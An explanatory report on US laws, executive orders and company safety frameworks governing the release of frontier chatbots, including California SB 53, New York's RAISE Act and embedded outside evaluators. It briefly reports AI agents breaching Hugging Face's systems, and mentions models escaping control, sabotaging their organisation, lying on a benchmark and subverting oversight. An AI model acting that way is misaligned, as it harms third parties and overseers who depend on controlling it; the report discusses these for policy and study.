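# Legal and voluntary constraints on releasing frontier conversational AI systems in the United States

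## What counts as a release, and what can constrain one

No general federal statute in the United States determines whether a company may release a powerful chatbot to the public, so the company decides. Its own published promises, state laws, federal testing programmes, export controls and the prospect of lawsuits all influence that decision. Calling all of these "regulation" obscures how much they differ, since a company that ignores one may face a fine, a court order, bad press or nothing at all.

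### The model and the product built on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns a user's text into a useful reply. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators have instead used the amount of computing that goes into training. California's transparency law for frontier developers, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a model once its training has taken more than 10^26 computing operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. This is a rough measure of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the first, largest stage of training and from extra computing when the model is used.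 California's count includes the refinement but not the computing during use, so two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

People almost always use a model as part of a conversational system, which also includes instructions, memory, filters and an interface. Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and software that processes content. The model and the system can belong to different companies, as when a shop builds a customer-service bot on a model it rents from a developer. Legislators then have to decide which company is responsible for what.

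The systems around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and, on the same day, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products use the same underlying model, as Axios also reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers), and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic said this affects fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity filter. A rule based on how much computing went into a model would treat the two products alike, while a rule based on what members of the public can get from a chatbot would treat them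 quite differently.

### The channels

In a discussion of law, release is best defined broadly as making a model or product available outside the developer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Companies today use five main channels, four of which fit on that scale.

A partner preview gives chosen organisations access before the public, or instead of the public. According to *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* (Urwin, 2026), Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.4-Cyber. A programming interface lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. A public app lets anyone with an account use the finished conversational system. Anthropic used all three in its June launch. Partners got Mythos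 5, and software developers could use Fable 5 through the programming interface for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Subscribers could use Fable 5 in their app, but at no extra cost for only the first two weeks, because the company could not predict demand.

When a developer publishes a model's weights for download, anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a developer makes available from what people can actually use. It calculates that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. That is too expensive for most individuals but not for a large company. The figure applies to one large model in early 2025, and the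 same paper notes that small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer.

The bigger difference is that a developer cannot see what a stranger does with a model on the stranger's own machine, or take the file back. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, publishing weights creates permanent access to whatever the model can do. With a hosted model, the developer can update or shut down every instance when a problem appears. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason to begin with a small group on a hosted service and widen access gradually. Anthropic has since suspended access to both of its new models after the federal government intervened, and later restored it.

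The fifth channel, an update to a product already in use, has no obvious place on Solaiman's scale. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers keep fine-tuning models after launch and connecting them to new sources of information, so the model in an existing app gains abilities over time without a full retraining. This raises the question of which changes are large enough to count as a new release. California's statute applies to a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and it leaves it to the largest developers to explain, in their own safety documents, how they decide when a model has been substantially modified.

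Giving outside testers access to a model is generally not a release. California's definition of deployment excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partner previews are harder to classify because the partners often test the model and use it for real work at the same time, so the answer depends largely on which purpose is primary.

### Binding rules, voluntary commitments and general duties

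A binding rule requires or forbids a company to do something, and breaking it is punishable in itself. For example, a large developer that launches a new frontier model without the public report California requires risks a civil penalty even if the model never hurts anyone.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law obliged the company to make. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such promises from leading AI companies, on matters such as safety testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that measures of this kind carry no penalty for breach, and that nobody set up a way to monitor the companies' compliance. A company that breaks its promise damages its reputation, which may matter a lot or very little depending on who notices.

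However, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences under other laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safety test it never ran may face a deception case even though no law required the test. California goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, though they still choose much of what they promise. Brookings, a research institute, describes California's law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that officials can enforce.

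A general legal duty binds people and companies whatever their trade. The main example is the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, which applies to drivers, landlords and drug companies as well as AI developers. It doesn't specify tests or a computing threshold. Instead, a court decides what the duty required, usually after someone has been hurt, by looking at what the defendant knew and what a careful company would have done. Because the duty is so vague, it can cover harms that no legislator foresaw, but a developer can never be quite sure at launch that it has done enough.

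### Before release and after it

Whether a constraint is legally binding is a separate question from when it applies. Federal testing under Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) takes place before release but is voluntary, and the order disclaims any authority for a mandatory licence. California requires developers to publish a report, but they may do so on the day of the launch and need nobody's approval. A duty to publish by a certain date is much weaker than a duty to wait for permission, even though both fall before release.

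Other constraints apply only once people are using the product. California requires frontier developers to report certain serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of discovering them. Lawsuits come later, but the prospect of them can affect conduct earlier, since a developer that expects to defend its choices in court has a reason to test more carefully and keep records.

The case for acting early is strongest where a mistake is hard to reverse. Published weights are the clearest example, because a court can fine the developer but cannot recall the copies. For a hosted chatbot, the arguments for and against acting early are more evenly matched. Nobody knows everything a system will do until very many people have used it, so officials who write a rule beforehand may address the wrong danger. But if they wait for evidence of harm, some people will be injured before they act.

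### Who can make the rules

Congress could settle most of this with a statute that binds every developer in the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a federal requirement to test certain models before release as one option for Congress. Congress has passed neither such a requirement nor a comprehensive AI statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal legislation giving broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), written by lawyers from the American firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore and published by Slaughter and May that October, reported that this was still so. Older federal laws on fraud, trade and exports apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else.

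The president acts through executive orders, which Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) defines as directives to officials within the executive branch. An order can therefore constrain a private company only through an agency that already has some statutory power, and the next president can cancel it.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports had to cover the developers' training, their protection of the weights and their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supply for national defence. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Three days later, another order (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials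 to review everything that agencies had done under Order 14110.

Federal agencies have whatever powers Congress has given them. The Commerce Department controls exports, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices. The president can push an agency to use its powers in a new field. An order of December 2025, available on govinfo, calls on the commission's chairman to explain how the ban on deception applies to AI models. With Congress inactive, much of federal AI policy now comes from the president. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the national rules as set primarily by executive orders. By June 2026, the Axios newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) was reporting a pattern of interventions against single companies, with few published standards that others could follow.

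State legislatures have been far more active. Cravath counted more than 1,800 AI-related bills across 46 of them by July 2026. Most bills never become law, so the count reflects legislators' interest more than companies' legal obligations, but states have enacted statutes on chatbots, hiring, deepfakes and frontier models. A state can regulate how a company treats the state's residents even if the company is based elsewhere, so a company whose chatbot has users across the country may be subject to many states' laws.

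State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce many of these statutes and older consumer-protection laws by investigating companies, suing them and reaching settlements. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, though competitors will read its terms. Courts can act only when someone brings a case. They decide what the statutes mean and what reasonable care required, and they can award damages, order a company to stop a practice, or strike down a state law that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

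### An invented release

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. On 1 February 2027, it will launch a free chatbot built on that model, available through a website or an app to anyone aged 13 or over in any state. The weights will stay on the developer's servers.

The details matter because some American rules depend on the developer's revenue or the computing used to develop the model, while others depend on the users' age, the state where they live or the date a statute takes effect. The developer's lawyers need to know what must be ready before 1 February, whether anyone can stop the launch, and what duties the company will have to the chatbot's users afterwards, including when it replaces the model with a better one, perhaps only weeks later, under the same app name.

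## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

About two years before any state passed a law on frontier models, developers began promising to test their models before release and publish the results. They made some of these promises to governments, in short documents that many companies signed. The more specific promises are in safety frameworks, which each developer writes and revises for itself.

### Promises to governments

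In July 2023, seven companies accepted the eight commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more joined that September. Two of the commitments bear directly on release. The companies promised to put every major new model through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and to involve outside experts. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial test results. The preamble refers to a duty to make products safe before releasing them to the public, but none of the eight commitments requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in the tests.

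Commitments that concern particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover nearly every large release since. If the frontier moves, a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has to report on its models. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and it's unclear whether the newer state laws count.

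The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes three outcomes that the companies are expected to reach: managing severe risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about it. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Each was to publish a framework explaining this before the next summit, in February 2025. The commitment not to develop or deploy such a model is a real stopping rule, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

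The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent external evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. President Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive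 and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

### Anthropic's framework

A company safety framework usually has an if-then structure. The company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and lists the safeguards it will have in place once a model has that ability. Anthropic published the first such document in September 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version of May 2025, firmly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This had been the central promise for more than two years when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version effective from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no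 longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard if its rivals do not. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

The policy has four thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users exempt from the classifiers, continual testing for ways around them, and security against theft of the weights. A model reaches the next threshold if it could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists in helping to make novel weapons. Anthropic says it will extend the same protections to more kinds of use. Its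 recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and calls for a strong argument that even well-funded teams could not get significant help from the model or steal it.

Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the organisation that relies on them. For these systems, Anthropic mainly promises to report how its models behave and how it monitors them. The last threshold concerns the automation of research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This clarification makes the threshold harder to cross at a time when AI already does much of the work.

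Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve.

Anthropic still makes a firm promise to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold. If it clearly leads its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though only while it believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It may also pause in other cases.

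*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points have some merit, but the old promise was valuable because it might have been expensive to keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the original idea with the nonprofit evaluator METR, explains that one goal was to create a "forcing function": if a company cannot proceed without a safeguard, its staff have an urgent reason to build it. Anthropic now hopes to get some of that urgency from public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

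Smaller revisions have weakened Anthropic's policy in some places and strengthened it in others. In May 2025, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may be right, but the timing was awkward because the policy was meant to settle the requirements before the company needed to meet them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

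### The other companies' frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys the model. A "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

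That version also introduced a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

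Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for a list of dangers, to which the September 2025 version added harmful manipulation. Under that version, the company prepares a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find it adequate. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

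Meta's February 2025 framework identifies catastrophic outcomes and then the abilities that could produce them. If a model would provide significant uplift towards such an outcome, Meta keeps it inside a small research group until mitigations reduce the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" the outcome and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, it stops development. Senior staff make the decision. The word "uniquely" has some of the effect of a competitor clause, because a model that only matches what people can already get elsewhere would not meet that condition.

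xAI set numerical tests in August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. An outsider can check a number far more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimise". But a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have passed, and a low rate of answers to test questions tells us little about what a determined attacker could extract.

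### The invented release under Anthropic's policy

Suppose the hypothetical developer has adopted Anthropic's current policy word for word. The 3 × 10^26 operations used in training don't matter, since the policy has no computing threshold. If the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks the developer has already analysed in public, the developer must publish an analysis of the new model when it launches on 1 February. Otherwise, the developer can cover the model in the next of its general risk reports, which come out every three to six months.

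Its staff would then test whether the chatbot could help a science graduate make a biological weapon. If it could, the blocking classifiers, access controls and security measures would need to be running at launch. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would make the final decision. Employees could report a suspected breach anonymously, but nobody outside the company could stop the launch. The policy is about catastrophic risk, so it does not cover how the chatbot should treat a 13-year-old.

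When the developer replaces the model with a better one some weeks later, it again compares the new model's capability with that of models whose risks it has analysed. Those may not include the last model it launched, so small upgrades can add up.

### How well companies have kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues conducted the fullest test of the 2023 commitments, scoring 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores are better evidence of secrecy than of bad security, because a company may guard its weights well without disclosing how. Still, the public has little way of knowing whether most signatories kept this promise.

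The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on eight companies across 35 indicators and had outside experts grade the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. The grades reflect what the experts think companies should do, so a developer could keep all its promises and still get a poor grade.

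Compliance is easier to judge for individual releases. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which it reports safety results, and published one about three weeks later. Google said this was because the release was experimental. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The 2023 scope clause left room for such arguments, and neither is absurd. But members of the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a reporting promise is weak if a company can avoid it by choosing how to label its product.

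In a log of revisions to its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports several lapses of its own from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but it is hard to hold a company to account when it reports missing a deadline and also extends that deadline.

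Promises of early access have fared no better. Four large developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their models for testing before release. By late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), three of the four had yet to give the British government's testers the access they had agreed to. (Testing agreements with the US government came later.)

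### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of this record depends on what companies choose to disclose. In autumn 2026, two developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies, prompted by a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and another researcher investigated, but they had only six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic then pledged to embed evaluators with the access of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to do the same.

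Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator, on 15 October. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in a lower tier whose members need approval to publish.

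OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, on different terms:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control | OpenAI pre-approves the employees they may interview; Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
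| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

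OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, which in Apollo's case can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical post by the blogger thezvi, gives these terms. Transluce must send OpenAI its report before release, though the full version also goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and it included such a period in the principles it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

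The evaluators have been open about these limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's and promises to disclose which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its constraints as essential. Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, warned that those constraints might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

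Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluation do not yet exist, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). These points reasonably defend a pilot, but they do little to justify Altman's description of the access as employee-like.

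thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to hold back a launch.

### Reputation and competition

Some argue for relying on promises because breaking them hurts the developer. Journalists and rivals notice, business customers may switch to other companies, and employees who care about safety may protest or leave. Others object that delaying a release to keep a promise also hurts the developer, and hurts it more as competitors get closer.

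The events of 2026 give the first argument some support. Anthropic and OpenAI limited the previews of the first Mythos model and GPT-5.4-Cyber to partners, though no law required it, so competition did not stop either company from restricting access to a model. The evaluator programmes also began with one company matching another's pledge, under public pressure after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since also linked its programme to the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

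Employees seem to matter more than customers in holding developers to their commitments. Customers have given little sign of punishing a late safety report. Anthropic now shares its full risk reports with at least 200 staff, any of whom could object if the public version was misleading. But employees depend on the company for their jobs. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised, and said nobody had a good answer.

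The frameworks themselves make the objection look stronger. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the unconditional promise, and OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both take rivals' behaviour into account. A safeguard that only one company uses may protect the public very little, so this is not necessarily bad faith. Yet these companies have mostly responded to reputational pressure by publishing more and involving more outsiders, while keeping control of release decisions. Promises to delay release are the most vulnerable to competition, and they would also matter most if a model turned out to be dangerous.

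The hypothetical developer would feel that pressure strongly because it trails larger rivals. It does not have to sign any federal commitments, but California law requires it to have a framework and follow it.

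## State laws that require safety disclosures

Three states have turned some of these voluntary practices into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when Illinois's SB 315 also starts to apply. The laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Under these laws, a developer that meets those requirements can release any model.

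### Three versions of one law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill would have required the largest developers to accept outside audits and build an emergency shutdown, and would have made their liability for harm clearer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative.

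The experts reported in June 2025, after hearing from more than 60 others. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes their case for narrowly targeted rules. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) adds that they considered size alone a poor way to choose which models to regulate. They also thought outside evaluations were especially important because developers don't always share what they know. But SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, uses a computing threshold. It requires developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but doesn't require outside evaluations.

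New York has amended its law, and many summaries describe the version that no longer applies. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before they deployed it, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* also lists an annual independent audit. The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed both requirements. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that copies most of California's wording.

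Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says it uses the same template as the other two states' laws and that its most notable addition is a mandatory independent audit. The enacted text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, does not require the framework or the audit until 1 January 2028. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers could give up all three markets, so the laws probably also influence what people in other states can read about a model.

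### Who must do what

The three laws share their main definitions. All apply California's threshold of 10^26 operations to "foundation models", the statutory term for general-purpose models. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish a basic report on each model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers need a framework. The main penalty clause in each law also applies only to large developers, so smaller ones cannot be fined under it for ignoring their duties.

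A "catastrophic" risk here is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, or most of the everyday harms that a chatbot might do to one user at a time.

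| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
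| Published at or before release | Transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a fee |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
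| Deadline if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with a right to sue | None in the act | Yes, but no new right to sue |
| Who enforces it | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Office within the Department of Financial Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Emergency management agency and attorney general receive reports; attorney general sues |
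| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The whistleblower rules mainly protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else has to rely on older employment law. California gives covered employees an advantage in court. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a penalty such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

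### What the invented release must publish and file

The hypothetical developer is a large frontier developer in all three states if it earned its $2 billion in 2026. Its model's 3 × 10^26 operations are three times the threshold.

New York's financial regulator directs large developers to register by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The developer must file a statement giving its names, addresses and contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Illinois requires a similar statement from the same date. In either state, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement and the required payment. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a licence, but the statement contains nothing about the model's safety, and neither state's law lets officials reject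 it because they think the model is dangerous.

The developer must also publish a framework on its website. California requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. New York requires the same subjects, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each one. If the developer publishes its copy of Anthropic's policy as its framework, its lawyers will have to check that the policy covers all ten subjects. They should also review each promise in it carefully, since the company can now be fined for breaking one.

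By 1 February, the developer must publish a transparency report. The report must give the company's website and contact details, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It may put all this in a model card, and one document can probably satisfy all three states if the summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires. It may redact trade secrets and material whose disclosure would threaten security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

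In California and Illinois, the company must also have a channel for covered employees to raise concerns anonymously. It must give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern and inform its officers and directors every quarter.

After launch, the developer sends each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The developer may propose a different schedule, which needs the state's agreement in New York and Illinois. California requires only that the schedule be reasonable and that the developer communicate it in writing.

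The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident depends on the state and on what the company knows. If its staff learn facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March that make it reasonable to believe an incident has occurred, the company must report to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California allows 15 days from discovery, so if Monday counts as the discovery, that report is due by 16 March. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering the danger. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report to New York.

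### No minimum level of safety

None of the three statutes sets a level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model. Each requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" (California and Illinois) or "handles" (New York) its thresholds, safeguards and deployment decisions. The developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy, but it chooses what counts as good enough.

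California and New York penalize large developers for the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with their own framework. Illinois penalizes these failures and also failing to have the audit done. None of the three states' penalty clauses covers releasing a dangerous model. The earlier New York text required a test for unreasonable risk, though Mondaq observed that it did not define how much risk was unreasonable.

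Two large developers might each find that their new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If both release their models, the developer whose framework promised never to do so has broken the law, but the one that promised only to consult its safety committee first, and did so, has not. This gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, which is probably the most serious weakness in the law's design. Public criticism of weak frameworks gives developers a reason to strengthen them, but as with the voluntary commitments, nobody can be sure how strong that pressure is.

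A developer can also change its framework. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but the statutes don't require it to publish before acting on the change. On a literal reading, the hypothetical developer could loosen a threshold on 31 January, launch on 1 February and publish the change and its justification by 2 March. It might well avoid a penalty for this, but it would have difficulty hiding what it had done, because its transparency report would still have to summarise the assessments made under the framework on launch day, and any misleading statement about compliance would be a separate violation.

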